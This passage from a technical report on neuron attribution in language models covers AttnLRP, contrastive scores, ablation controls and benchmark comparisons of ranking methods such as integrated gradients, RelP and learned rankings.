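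*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a score of this form with ordinary gradients, and RelP uses one with LRP-style coefficients. For a prompt about "keys" and its counterfactual about "key", a neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two prompts and the model's choice of verb depends on that difference.

Suppose a neuron has a coefficient of 2 and an activation of 5, so its ordinary relevance is 10. If its activation on the counterfactual is 4.8, its contrastive score is only 0.4. The neuron contributes a lot to the target output, but almost none of that contribution depends on the detail we changed.

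Another neuron has an activation of 0 on the original prompt, an activation of 3 on the counterfactual and a coefficient of −1. Its ordinary relevance is zero because its activation is zero. Its contrastive score is $(0 - 3) \times (-1) = 3$, since raising its activation to 3 would lower the target output by about 3. The contrastive score can therefore find neurons whose inactivity keeps the target output high, which ordinary relevance always scores as zero.

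This score needs only one extra forward pass per pair, but the two prompts must align token by token. It also relies on the coefficient staying about the same as the activation changes, which is less likely when the two activations are far apart. Averaging the coefficients from both prompts may help, but requires a second backward pass.

### Ranking neurons and choosing how many to keep

Ranking neurons by signed score puts those that support the correct answer at the top and those that oppose it at the bottom. Li and colleagues use both groups, calling them good and bad neurons. They score neurons with integrated gradients instead of AttnLRP, but their selection method would work with either.

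For each of five example questions, they add up the scores from the three shuffled versions and take the top and bottom 5,000 neurons. They discard any neuron that is in the top group for one question and the bottom group for another, which would remove neuron A from the example above. They then add up each remaining neuron's scores across the five questions and keep the top 100 and bottom 100 neurons.

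To test the result, the researchers set good neurons to zero and doubled the activations of bad ones, 100 neurons in total. In Llama 2-7B, this lowered accuracy by an average of 51% of its original value over four tasks, compared with 35% for the best existing method. Changing only good neurons lowered it by 42%, and changing randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The researchers tried different mixes of good and bad neurons and reported the best, so the 51% may be somewhat optimistic if they chose the mix on the test questions.

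These comparisons don't show how much the shuffling helped, because Li and colleagues also added up scores over the shuffled questions for the strongest competing methods. Some of the selected neurons appeared in the lists for more than one task, and when the researchers changed 100 of these, accuracy fell by an average of 39%. Some of these neurons may help the model choose an answer letter, whatever the question is about. Scores on control questions in the same format could help identify them.

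They also varied the number of neurons on commonsense questions, where the model's original accuracy was 56%:

| Neurons changed | Relative fall in accuracy | Approximate accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 46% |
| 25 | 32% | 38% |
| 50 | 43% | 32% |
| 100 | 50% | 28% |
| 200 | 53% | 26% |
| 500 | 53% | 26% |

The effect levels off at about 100 neurons, when accuracy is already close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The model could therefore still have had other neurons that mattered. The logit difference can keep falling after accuracy reaches chance, so it's a better guide to when adding neurons to the set stops making a difference.

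A researcher should choose the number of neurons using the second set of prompts and fix it before looking at the final test set. Otherwise, trying many sizes and keeping the best one will make the neurons look more important than they are. Ranking the neurons separately on two halves of the scoring prompts shows which neurons' ranks depend on a few examples. This check is especially important with as few as five questions.

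### Checks on the scores

A simple check in the last layer can catch some coding errors before any neurons are tested. A neuron's relevance there should match its directly calculated contribution to the target output. A mismatch usually means the code reads the activation in the wrong place or multiplies by it twice.

One can test the rest of the network by running the zero-bias check that Arras and colleagues suggest with the attention weights also held constant, as in CP-LRP. The input tokens' relevance should then add up to the target output, apart from small rounding errors. Restoring AttnLRP's attention rules should change the total only by the amount the softmax layers absorb.

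The relevance absorbed by the softmax is worth recording for each layer. It equals the relevance that reaches the attention weights minus the relevance the softmax passes on to the attention logits, excluding positions the head isn't allowed to attend to. If a layer absorbs a lot, the scores of earlier neurons that direct its attention may be too low. A small total doesn't rule this out, because positive and negative amounts can cancel between heads.

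Finally, the ranking should stay similar when the model runs in a different number format. The LXT tutorial uses bfloat16, which can represent values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. Logits of 20.00 and 20.05 would both round to 20.00, and rounding inside the network can add further errors. Repeating some prompts in 32-bit precision and comparing the top 100 neurons shows how much the ranking depends on rounding. If many of those neurons change, the study needs a more precise format or prompts with larger logit differences.

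## Testing the selected neurons by changing them

Researchers often begin by looking at the texts that activate each top-ranked neuron and the words it promotes. This gives them a hypothesis to test by ablation.

### Reading a neuron

Activation maximisation is a search for the inputs that activate a neuron most. Achtibat and colleagues applied it to the feed-forward neurons of Phi-1.5, using a collection of Wikipedia summaries. To see which words in a passage mattered, they ran AttnLRP backwards from the neuron's activation instead of from a logit. For neuron 3948 in layer 17, the passages that activated it most gave winter temperatures, and the relevant tokens included "coldest", "freezing" and "January".

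Vocabulary projection estimates how much one unit of a neuron's activation would raise each token's logit, ignoring the final normalisation and any effect on later layers. It multiplies the neuron's row of the feed-forward output matrix by the model's final output matrix, which gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. For neuron 3948, "freezing" scored 1.07, "Arctic" 0.76, "skiing" 0.55 and "Rudolph" 0.39.

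The two readings are independent, since a neuron that responds to cold weather could promote any words. Here they agree, so "cold places" is a plausible label. Neuron 2207 in layer 20 responds to teachers, but mainly in reports of misconduct, so "teachers" would be too broad a label.

Achtibat and colleagues show the top 10 passages for neurons like this one, which cover only the upper end of the neuron's range. A neuron with an activation of 10 on a few cold-weather passages and 3 on thousands of passages about other subjects would seem to respond only to cold weather, although most of its total activation would come from the other subjects.

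### The ice bear experiment

Neuron 3948 was the one that stood out when Achtibat and colleagues traced the prediction "Arctic". For "sweets" after "Children love to eat sugar and", the most relevant neuron was 5687 in layer 18, whose vocabulary projection favours words about candy and temptation. A third neuron, 4104 in layer 17, is associated with dryness, thirst and sand. Changing these neurons altered how the model continued "Ice bears live in the":

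| Change | Continuation |
|---|---|
| None | "Arctic" |
| 3948 switched off, 5687 strongly amplified | "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store" |
| 4104 amplified | "desert" |

The overview figure in the paper suggests that they switched off 3948 in the desert case too.

These results show that the neurons can steer the output, but amplification is a weak test of whether the model normally relies on them. Suppose a neuron raises the logit of "candy" by 0.5 per unit of activation. Setting its activation to 40 would add about 20 to that logit, probably enough to exceed the logit of "Arctic" on any prompt. Many neurons with similar output weights could do the same, even if they contribute little when the model generates text about sweets.

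Achtibat and colleagues don't report a test with only neuron 3948 switched off, how strongly they amplified the other neurons, or what amplifying random neurons did. We can't tell from a few chosen prompts whether neuron 3948 matters for cold places in general or only for this sentence. To find out, one could switch it off alone on a few hundred questions about cold places and a few hundred about hot ones.

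### Choosing the replacement value

An ablation has to replace the activation with something, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4.2 on the prompt, 4.0 on average and 1.0 on the counterfactual prompt. If its coefficient from the backward pass is 2, the estimated effects are:

| Replacement | New activation | Estimated fall in target output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 8.4 |
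| Average | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Counterfactual | 1.0 | 6.4 |

Setting a neuron's activation to zero naturally matches ordinary relevance, which also measures contributions from zero. But if the activation is almost always near 4, setting it to zero puts the network in a state it is rarely in, which may cause some of the damage.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its average avoids this problem, which is why Mishra (2026) uses the average to score attention heads in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*. However, this replacement removes only the difference between the neuron's activation on this prompt and its average. A neuron that makes the same contribution to every prompt would therefore appear to do nothing, even if the model needs that contribution.

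Counterfactual replacement tests whether a neuron carries the detail that differs between the two prompts, so it suits neurons chosen by contrastive score. When a researcher replaces many neurons at once, the new values are consistent with each other because they come from a single real run. But the result applies only to the chosen contrast.

If the model generates a long answer, an ablation that covers the whole prompt should also continue for each new token.

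### Removing the set or keeping only the set

Removing a set of neurons tests whether the model can do a task without them, and keeping the set while ablating everything else tests whether they are enough. The results can differ because, if other neurons can also do the task, removing a set that is enough changes little. Feucht and colleagues ran both tests on their 28 addition neurons, but only within one layer.

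Whether the selected neurons are enough for a capability depends on what else stays in the model. A model that keeps 100 feed-forward neurons and all its attention heads is much more likely to retain the capability than one that keeps 100 neurons and only a handful of heads.

*Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a keep-only test with AttnLRP on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. The model had to identify the indirect object, such as "Mary" in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The researchers scored the model's components on six sets of 128 such prompts, then removed components in order from least to most relevant and tracked accuracy. As long as accuracy stays flat, the model can do without the removed components, until a sudden drop shows that the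 pruning has reached essential ones.

The researchers could remove many feed-forward neurons before accuracy fell. Removing attention heads worked poorly whichever method ranked them, and the researchers suggest that the heads all work together on this task.

Accuracy can stay the same while the model's confidence drops sharply. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) therefore also reports the logit difference and the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens have changed. It repeats the search with five random seeds on Llama 3.2-1B to check whether the search keeps the same components each time.

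### Random sets, held-out prompts and control tasks

Each random set used for comparison should have the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set, because the same change can do more damage in some layers than in others.

The random neurons should also match the selected set in activity. Zeroing a neuron removes the vector $h_n\mathbf{v}_n$, whose length is $|h_n|\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_n\rVert$, from the residual stream. If the selected neurons write long vectors and the random ones write very short ones, zeroing the selected set will do more damage whatever its role. Choosing random neurons whose vectors have a similar average length makes the comparison fairer.

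One random set isn't enough, because some sets will do more harm than others by luck. The probability that the selected set does more harm than each of 20 random sets by chance is 1 in 21, or about 5%. With 99 random sets, it falls to 1%.

The final measurements should use the held-out test prompts. At least one control task should share the format of the target task, and another should share its content. The model's accuracy on each control task also has to be high enough to fall, because a model that is already guessing can't lose much accuracy.

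Very easy control tasks create the opposite problem, because accuracy on them can stay high even when an ablation does damage. Suppose the correct answer leads by 15 logits when the model copies a number and by 3 when it subtracts. An ablation that reduces both leads by 4 would ruin subtraction but leave copying perfect. Reporting the logit difference alongside accuracy shows that both tasks were damaged equally.

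For models that write out their reasoning, the choice of which tokens to measure also matters. Mishra tested four Qwen-based models on school maths problems and found that they predicted the final answer almost perfectly once their own reasoning was in the prompt, because the reasoning usually stated the answer. An ablation can therefore damage the reasoning without changing the loss on the answer tokens.

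Mishra demonstrated the drawback by removing 40 to 44 of the 336 attention heads in each of two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Accuracy was about 28 points lower in one model and 32 in the other when the heads were chosen by their effect on the answer tokens rather than the reasoning tokens. Mishra tested heads, but the same drawback would apply to a test of neurons. It is safer to have the ablated model solve each problem from the beginning.

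### A worked example

Suppose we select 100 neurons for subtraction and ablate them. We test the model on 500 new subtraction prompts and 500 prompts where it only has to copy a number from a sentence. These accuracies are invented:

| Model | Subtraction | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92% | 97% |
| 100 selected neurons ablated | 41% | 93% |
| 100 random neurons ablated (average of 20 matched sets) | 88% | 95% |

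Subtraction accuracy falls by 51 points when we change the selected neurons and by 4 points when we change the random sets, so about 47 points of the loss depend on which neurons we chose. For copying, the difference is 2 points. With 500 prompts, an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about 1 point, so the copying difference could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that the model needs the selected neurons for subtraction and that their main function isn't writing numbers. If copying had fallen to 50%, the second conclusion would be wrong. The model still gets 41% of the subtractions right, far more than it could by guessing, so other neurons must support part of the ability.

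The results don't show that the neurons are specific to subtraction. Performance on addition might have fallen just as far, in which case "arithmetic neurons" would be a better name. It would also help to see which subtractions the model now gets wrong. If their correct answers are all between 150 and 180, the selected neurons cover only part of the task.

### Why removing one neuron at a time can fail

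Ablating neurons one at a time can miss neurons that do the same job. Suppose two neurons have activations $a$ and $b$, and a later part of the network computes $\min(1, a + b)$. If both activations are 1, setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0.

With $a = b = 1$, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. AttnLRP's identity rule passes the output's relevance of 1 back to the sum, and the ε-rule divides it equally between the neurons. The gradient is zero because a small change in either activation leaves the output at 1.

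| Measure | First neuron | Second neuron | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP relevance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in output after removal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing either neuron alone changes nothing because the other keeps the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Someone who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, while AttnLRP correctly assigns relevance to them as a pair.

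AttnLRP doesn't always succeed here. A ReLU network could compute the same output using $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. At $a = b = 1$ the ReLU is inactive, so the constant 1 absorbs all the relevance and both neurons score zero. The score of 0.5 depends on the network applying the limit as a single element-wise function.

We can't test every combination, because a set of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs and about $10^{30}$ subsets. Instead, we can ablate growing groups from the top of the ranking, such as the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 neurons. We can also ablate the whole set and restore neurons one at a time. In the example, restoring either neuron brings the output back to 1.

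Another option is to use the scores to make a generous shortlist, then search it for neurons that work together. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for connections between components. It makes the shortlist with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping activations, then uses a slower method that optimises the whole set of connections. On the indirect-object task, this kept a group of cooperating attention heads that attribution patching alone discarded when it had to remove most of the network.

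Removing one neuron at a time can also fail because the effects are too small to measure. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 250,880 feed-forward neurons, Mishra found that ablating one neuron typically changed the loss by 0.00002, while disturbances the size of rounding errors changed it by about 0.0001. Rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30, and 0.78 for groups of 100.

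Mishra also ablated 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared each group's effect with the sum of its neurons' separate effects. The two had different signs in 90% of the groups. The paper concludes that the neurons' effects cancel. Measurement error could also explain much of the disagreement, because the sum of 100 effects smaller than the rounding error may be mostly error. The typical effect is also a poor guide to the few neurons at the top of a ranking, whose effects may be large enough to test individually.

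### Language neurons in CRANE

*CRANE* uses relevance scores and ablation to study language ability in Llama 2-7B. The researchers used AttnLRP to score feed-forward units on English, Chinese and Vietnamese text. They counted each column of the layers' weight matrices as a neuron, so some of these units may not be neurons as this report uses the term.

For each unit and language, the researchers calculated the kurtosis of the unit's relevance across the texts. Kurtosis is high when a few values are extreme. They selected units with a normalised kurtosis above 1 in the target language and low kurtosis in the others. This favours units that matter a lot on a few texts. A unit that contributed steadily to every Vietnamese sentence could have low kurtosis and not be selected. The paper doesn't give the number of units selected.

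The researchers then set each group of neurons to zero and tested the model on a different multiple-choice benchmark for each language. Random groups of the same size, from the same types of layer, served as controls.

| Units set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| English group | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Random, same size | 42.5% | 31.8% | 36.8% |
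| Chinese group | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random, same size | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Vietnamese group | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, same size | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |

Zeroing the Vietnamese group gave the clearest result. It lowered the Vietnamese score by 15 points, compared with 1 point for the random group. But it also lowered the English score by 11 points, as much as zeroing the English group did.

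The Chinese group failed the test because changing it harmed performance in Chinese less than changing the random group did, and less than it harmed performance in English or Vietnamese. The paper nevertheless says its method beat the random baseline in every setting.

The English group looks less selective once we allow for guessing. All three benchmarks have four options per question, so chance is 25%. Changing the English group removed about 53% of the model's above-chance score in English, less than the 69% it removed in Chinese and the 75% in Vietnamese.

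The benchmarks also differ in content, since the English and Chinese ones test academic knowledge while the Vietnamese one, Belebele, tests reading comprehension. The "Vietnamese" group could therefore include units for reading comprehension in any language. Belebele has the same questions in 122 language variants, so its English and Chinese versions would have been a better control.

The best evidence of selectivity comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers zeroed the same units in the chat version of the model. Zeroing the Vietnamese group lowered the Vietnamese score from 40.7% to 28.7%, but the English score only from 47.2% to 44.3% and the Chinese score only from 34.9% to 32.8%. This suggests that some of the units kept their role through further training, although the paper reports no results for random groups in the chat model and the benchmarks still differ.

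Random ablation did more damage when the original model gave open-ended answers. GPT-4o, another language model, rated the English answers 3.2 out of 10 before any change. Removing the English group lowered the rating to 1.6, and removing a random group of the same size lowered it to 2.1, so most of the loss came from how many units were removed, not which ones.

### Removing neurons for toxic and repetitive text

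Hatefi and colleagues tried to remove unwanted behaviour from OPT-125M. They scored its neurons on 93 prompts that had produced highly toxic responses and on 128 samples of ordinary web text. They then removed neurons with much higher relevance for the prompts than for the web text.

Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the feed-forward layers, lowered the average toxicity of the responses, though the effect varied between prompts. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed about the same.

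They used the same approach for repetition, with 53 prompts that made the model repeat itself. They measured repetition by dividing the number of different tokens in a response by its total number of tokens. Removing just 20 neurons made the responses more varied without noticeably increasing perplexity. Removing about 7,000 individual weights also worked, and they recommend this for repetition.

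These results are useful for a method that needs no retraining, but they are weaker evidence about what the neurons do. For individual prompts, Hatefi and colleagues show the changes on the same prompts they used to choose the neurons, and they do not describe testing random sets of neurons. They also picked those prompts because the original responses were extreme. Almost any disturbance that changes an extreme response is likely to make it less extreme, just as a small disturbance can get a model out of a repeating loop. Testing matched random sets and new prompts would show how much of the improvement came from the choice of neurons.

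Perplexity is also a limited check on side effects. In one of Mishra's 7-billion-parameter models, the pruned version with the lower loss on reasoning text scored about 20 percentage points lower on maths problems, although three runs were too few to be sure of the gap. A model that loses 100 neurons could similarly keep its perplexity on Wikipedia text and still get worse at a task that is rarely needed to predict that text.

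Hatefi and colleagues used more direct tests when they compressed larger models. They removed the least relevant half of the weights in each row of the linear layers' weight matrices, then measured average accuracy on seven tasks. As a control, they instead removed the half with the smallest values.

| Model | Unchanged | Lowest relevance removed | Smallest weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 48.7% | 44.7% | 41.4% |
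| Llama 2-7B | 59.7% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3-8B | 63.9% | 55.2% | 38.8% |

The relevance scores clearly helped identify weights the models could do without, especially in Llama 3-8B. But a simpler score, which multiplies each weight's size by the strength of its input, did slightly better in all three models without a backward pass. The experiment also tested individual weights and general ability, so it doesn't show that AttnLRP can find the neurons for a particular task.

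## How well AttnLRP ranks neurons compared with other methods

Most comparisons between AttnLRP and other methods test how well they rank the tokens of a prompt. AttnLRP did well in several of these. Tests of how well the methods rank neurons or similar internal units are more recent, and their results are more mixed.

### Evidence from input tokens

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods on Llama 2-7B, using passages from Wikipedia. They perturbed the tokens in order of relevance, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and scored each method by the area between the two curves, where larger is better. AttnLRP scored 10.93. Gradient-weighted attention rollout, which weights attention by its gradients and combines the layers, scored 9.79, and CP-LRP scored 7.85.

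The second-best method can't be used to find neurons, because it produces only a map of relevant tokens. AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP depends on the model and the test, since CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out effects better than AttnLRP did in BERT.

In 2025, Arras and colleagues compared several forms of LRP, gradient methods and ALTI-Logit (another method that divides a logit into contributions) without damaging the input. They took sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject and checked each method's scores against annotations of the relevant words. The test assumes that the model relies on the same words a person would.

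Both kinds of test can miss errors at the level of neurons, because a token's relevance is the sum of what many neurons pass back to it. Suppose two neurons respond equally to 68 in "226 − 68 =", but only one affects the answer. A method that assigns all the relevance to the wrong neuron can still give 68 the right score.

### The 2026 audit of weight rows

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, used seven methods to rank the internal units of five language models. To test the rankings directly, they set the lowest-ranked units to zero without retraining and measured the damage, then repeated the test with the highest-ranked units. If a ranking is good, removing the lowest-ranked units should do little damage and removing the highest-ranked ones should do a lot.

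The methods included AttnLRP, integrated gradients with 16 steps, and a consensus that averages their ranks. The simple baselines were random order, average weight size, average output size, and weight size multiplied by input strength. The researchers calculated the data-based scores on 128 short samples of Wikipedia text and measured perplexity on 256 others.

The ranked units are rows of weight matrices, including those in attention, so they don't correspond exactly to neurons. But two-thirds of the 1.38 million rows in Llama-3.1-8B produce one of the two factors whose product is a feed-forward neuron's activation, and setting either row to zero switches the neuron off. The table gives perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows, so lower is better.

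| Model | Random | Best simple baseline | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 548,318 | 93,828 | 288 | 603 | 149 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 101,662 | 48,289 | 599 | 993 | 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 762,286 | 139,874 | 830 | 98 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.2 million | 65,900 | 724 | 229 | 187 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.2 billion | 316,743 | 514 | 135 | 141 |

AttnLRP did far better than the simple baselines on every model. It beat integrated gradients on the two smallest models but lost to it on the three largest, by a factor of eight on Llama-3.1-8B.

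Even so, removing 30% of the rows badly damaged every model. Gemma's perplexity was 19 before any rows were removed. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight standard tasks fell from 67% to 38% with integrated gradients, 32% with random removal, and 29% with AttnLRP. Average accuracy with AttnLRP was also slightly below random in the two smaller Llama models, but above random in Qwen and Gemma.

The comparison with random rows also favors AttnLRP because of how rows pair into neurons. Removing 30% of rows at random switches off about half of the neurons, since a neuron stays active only if both of its rows remain, which happens 49% of the time. AttnLRP's half rule gives the two factors equal relevance, so if the row scores follow this rule, both rows of a neuron tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff. Removing 30% of rows then switches off closer to 30% of the neurons, which could account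 for part of AttnLRP's advantage.

A control experiment by Eswar and colleagues raises a more serious doubt about AttnLRP's ranking. On Llama-3.1-8B, they kept the number of rows that AttnLRP had chosen in each layer but picked the rows at random. This gave a perplexity of 459, better than the 830 from AttnLRP's own choice. The same control for integrated gradients gave 1,301, compared with 98 for its real ranking. On this model, AttnLRP seems to have found layers that could lose many rows but not the right rows to remove, while integrated gradients found both.

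The setup may have put AttnLRP at a disadvantage. The researchers traced relevance back from the next-token loss, whereas Achtibat and colleagues start from a logit to avoid losing relevance at the final softmax. The result also concerns the lowest-ranked neurons, and someone studying a capability usually cares about the highest-ranked ones.

The test of the highest-ranked rows provides limited evidence about the ranking methods. After the researchers removed 30% of these rows, nearly every perplexity was above 100,000. A model that guessed uniformly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 128,000, so these models were completely broken. Removing the rows AttnLRP ranked highest raised perplexity more than using integrated gradients on three of the five models, but less than random removal on Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma. Differences between perplexities this high can be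 mostly noise. On Gemma, removing rows from one end of a random ranking gave a perplexity of 3.2 billion and removing them from the other end gave 148 million, although neither end should matter more.

Checking that a ranking is repeatable is worthwhile, but a repeatable ranking can still be wrong. The baseline that multiplies weights by inputs gave nearly the same order with 8 samples as with 128 (correlation 0.9998), yet removing its lowest-ranked rows destroyed the model. AttnLRP's correlation was lower, at 0.913.

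The consensus ranking had the lowest perplexity on four models and nearly matched integrated gradients on the fifth. On Llama-3.1-8B, its perplexity was 119 even when the researchers shuffled the ranks from integrated gradients before averaging, compared with 830 for AttnLRP alone, so agreement between the methods explains only part of the improvement. In a separate experiment on refusal, AttnLRP and integrated gradients both found rows that could change the behaviour, but the rows mostly differed, and the better method depended on the model.

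### Learning a ranking

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora et al., September 2026) compares methods for ranking feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, counting each neuron at each token position separately. It also introduces a method that learns the ranking.

The learned method first gives every neuron a score of zero. At each training step, it picks a random number $k$ and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$. It uses these weights to blend each neuron's activation on the original prompt with its activation on a counterfactual prompt, where a weight of 1 keeps the original activation and a weight of 0 replaces it with the counterfactual one. It then adjusts the scores to increase the logit of the original answer relative to the counterfactual answer. Because $k$ varies, the final scores give a single ranking that should work for both small and large sets of neurons.

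To evaluate a ranking, Arora and colleagues keep the top $k$ neurons and replace the others with their counterfactual values. If $L_k$ is the resulting logit difference, then

$$\text{faithfulness}(k) = \frac{L_k - L_0}{L_{\text{all}} - L_0}$$

where $L_0$ is the logit difference with every neuron replaced and $L_{\text{all}}$ is the one with none replaced. A faithfulness of 0 means that the kept neurons restore nothing, and 1 means that they restore the model's full preference for the original answer.

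CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the proportion of neurons kept. The standard calculation uses ten proportions from 0.1% to 100% and joins the points with straight lines. A random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness stays near zero until half of the neurons are kept and then rises to 1.

On agreement sentences in which a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb, AttnLRP had a CPR of 2.07. Expected gradients, a form of integrated gradients that uses less compute by taking one random point between the two prompts each time, scored 1.96. The learned ranking scored 7.66, and an older learned mask, differentiable binary masking (DBM), scored 7.40.

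The next table shows results averaged over four kinds of agreement sentence and four arithmetic tasks. Attribution patching is the contrastive score computed with ordinary gradients. The last two columns show results from the same tasks and model, but for ranking whole attention heads and feed-forward layers instead of neurons.

| Method | Neurons: CPR | Neurons: compactness | Heads and layers: CPR | Heads and layers: compactness |
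|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching | 1.49 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 | 1.14 | 0.50 |
| Expected gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 | 1.11 | 0.49 |
| AttnLRP | 1.63 | 0.54 | 1.09 | 0.44 |
| DBM | 4.76 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 0.44 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 6.22 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
| Matryoshka, favouring small sets | 3.90 | 0.62 | 1.38 | 0.51 |

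AttnLRP had the best or tied for best CPR on all eight neuron tasks among the methods that don't learn a ranking. Its lead over attribution patching grew when Arora and colleagues ranked neurons and attention heads together, with AttnLRP averaging 1.65 and attribution patching 1.33. The methods that learn a ranking still scored much higher.

### What CPR rewards

Faithfulness can exceed 1, so a CPR of 6.22 doesn't mean that the learned ranking explains the model almost four times as well as AttnLRP. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the full model and −3 with every neuron replaced. If keeping half of the neurons raises it to 13, faithfulness is (13 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 16/8 = 2. The logit difference is higher than in the full model because the neurons that normally lower it now have their counterfactual values.

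This is useful for finding neurons that oppose an answer, but the resulting network no longer behaves like the original. The learned method also trains on almost the same quantity that CPR measures, so we should expect it to score well.

Arora and colleagues themselves criticize CPR for two reasons. First, faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some set sizes can make up for poor values at others. Second, large sets dominate the score, because sets with more than 20% of the neurons cover 80% of the range of sizes, while sets with less than 1% cover only 0.9% of it. Finding the 100 most important neurons could therefore add almost nothing to a method's score.

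Their alternative, compactness, replaces faithfulness with the share of prompts on which the original answer's logit stays above the counterfactual answer's. This share can't exceed 1. Compactness then averages the share over set sizes on a logarithmic scale, so if sizes range from 0.1% to 100%, sets below 1% get a third of the weight.

The order of the methods changes a lot with the metric. DBM scores 4.76 on CPR, well above AttnLRP, but only 0.25 on compactness, less than half of AttnLRP's score. Integrated gradients beat AttnLRP on all eight neuron tasks, by a wider margin on arithmetic, where it averaged 0.52 to AttnLRP's 0.44. The learned ranking came first only when the researchers trained it more often on small sets.

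Compactness is the more relevant measure for someone looking for a short list of neurons, but it has weaknesses too. It only tests whether the original answer has a higher logit than the counterfactual one, so a lead of 0.1 logits counts the same as a lead of 10, and a model can pass even if a third answer now has the highest logit.

The results also depend on what value replaces the unselected components. When Arora and colleagues used zero instead of counterfactual values, AttnLRP did much better than the expected gradients method. The table above is therefore not enough to choose a ranking method for a study that zeroes neurons.

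### Neurons compared with heads and layers

Evidence about whole heads and layers can be misleading for neurons, because ordinary gradients work much worse for the larger components. AttnLRP's rules therefore improve scores much more for heads and layers than for neurons. On the four arithmetic tasks, attribution patching, which uses ordinary gradients, scored 0.14 for heads and layers, slightly below random, while AttnLRP scored between 0.72 and 1.19. For neurons on the same tasks, attribution patching scored between 1.00 and 1.60, and AttnLRP scored between 1.19 and 1.74.

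One likely reason is that a whole layer's score is the sum of thousands of products, so small errors in the gradients can add up, and an error in a single large entry can decide the layer's rank. Arora and colleagues found that the weak methods' results differed from the strong methods' mainly for feed-forward layers, not attention heads.

By contrast, the learned ranking's CPR was 33% higher than AttnLRP's for heads and layers and nearly four times as high for neurons. There are many more neurons than heads and layers, so training has more opportunities to replace exactly the units that oppose the answer.

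### Attribution patching and its errors

Attribution patching uses two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of replacing each component's activation, regardless of the number of components. Activation patching, which actually makes each replacement, needs a separate forward pass for each component.

The estimate is a first-order approximation, so it assumes that the gradient is constant between the two activations. Suppose the target output depends on a neuron's activation $h$ as $4h - h^2$, and $h$ is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Replacing the original activation with the counterfactual one lowers the output from 4 to 0. But the gradient is zero at $h = 2$, so attribution patching estimates an effect of zero.

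A second-order correction adds a term for the curvature:

$$f(h) - f(h') \approx f'(h)\,(h - h') - \tfrac{1}{2} f''(h)\,(h - h')^2$$

Here the first term is 0 and the second is 4, which gives the correct fall of 4. We can get the same answer without second derivatives by averaging the gradients at the two activations. The gradients are 0 and 4, so their average is 2, and multiplying that by the change in activation of 2 gives 4.

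In a real network, the gradient on the counterfactual prompt comes from a run in which all the other neurons have changed too, so the average estimates the neuron's share of the whole difference between the prompts. This can differ from the effect of replacing that neuron alone. Integrated gradients has the same property, but it takes gradients at many points between the prompts, so it also handles curves that a second-order correction can't describe.

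AttnLRP instead handles curvature by replacing some gradients with fixed rules. These rules can also be wrong for a particular neuron, but they don't require any extra points.

### RelP

RelP keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from an LRP backward pass. It uses the same rules as AttnLRP for normalisation, activation functions and gates. It treats attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does.

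The *RelP* paper tests how closely scores from RelP and attribution patching match those from activation patching. It uses 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences, like the one about Mary and John, in which the two people swap roles. For feed-forward layer outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also matched activation patching better in the other seven models, with the largest gains for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream.

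This is strong evidence that ordinary gradients can fail completely and that LRP rules can fix them. But it doesn't test the scores of individual neurons, because the researchers summed the scores over each vector before comparing them. Errors of +5 and −5 on two neurons in the same vector would cancel out.

Arora and colleagues got much weaker results from RelP when they ranked heads and layers. The figures in the next table are averages over 12 combinations of model and task, including multiple-choice questions, so they differ from those for the eight earlier tasks.

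| Method | How it treats attention | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Ordinary gradients | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | Weights held constant | 0.72 | 0.26 |
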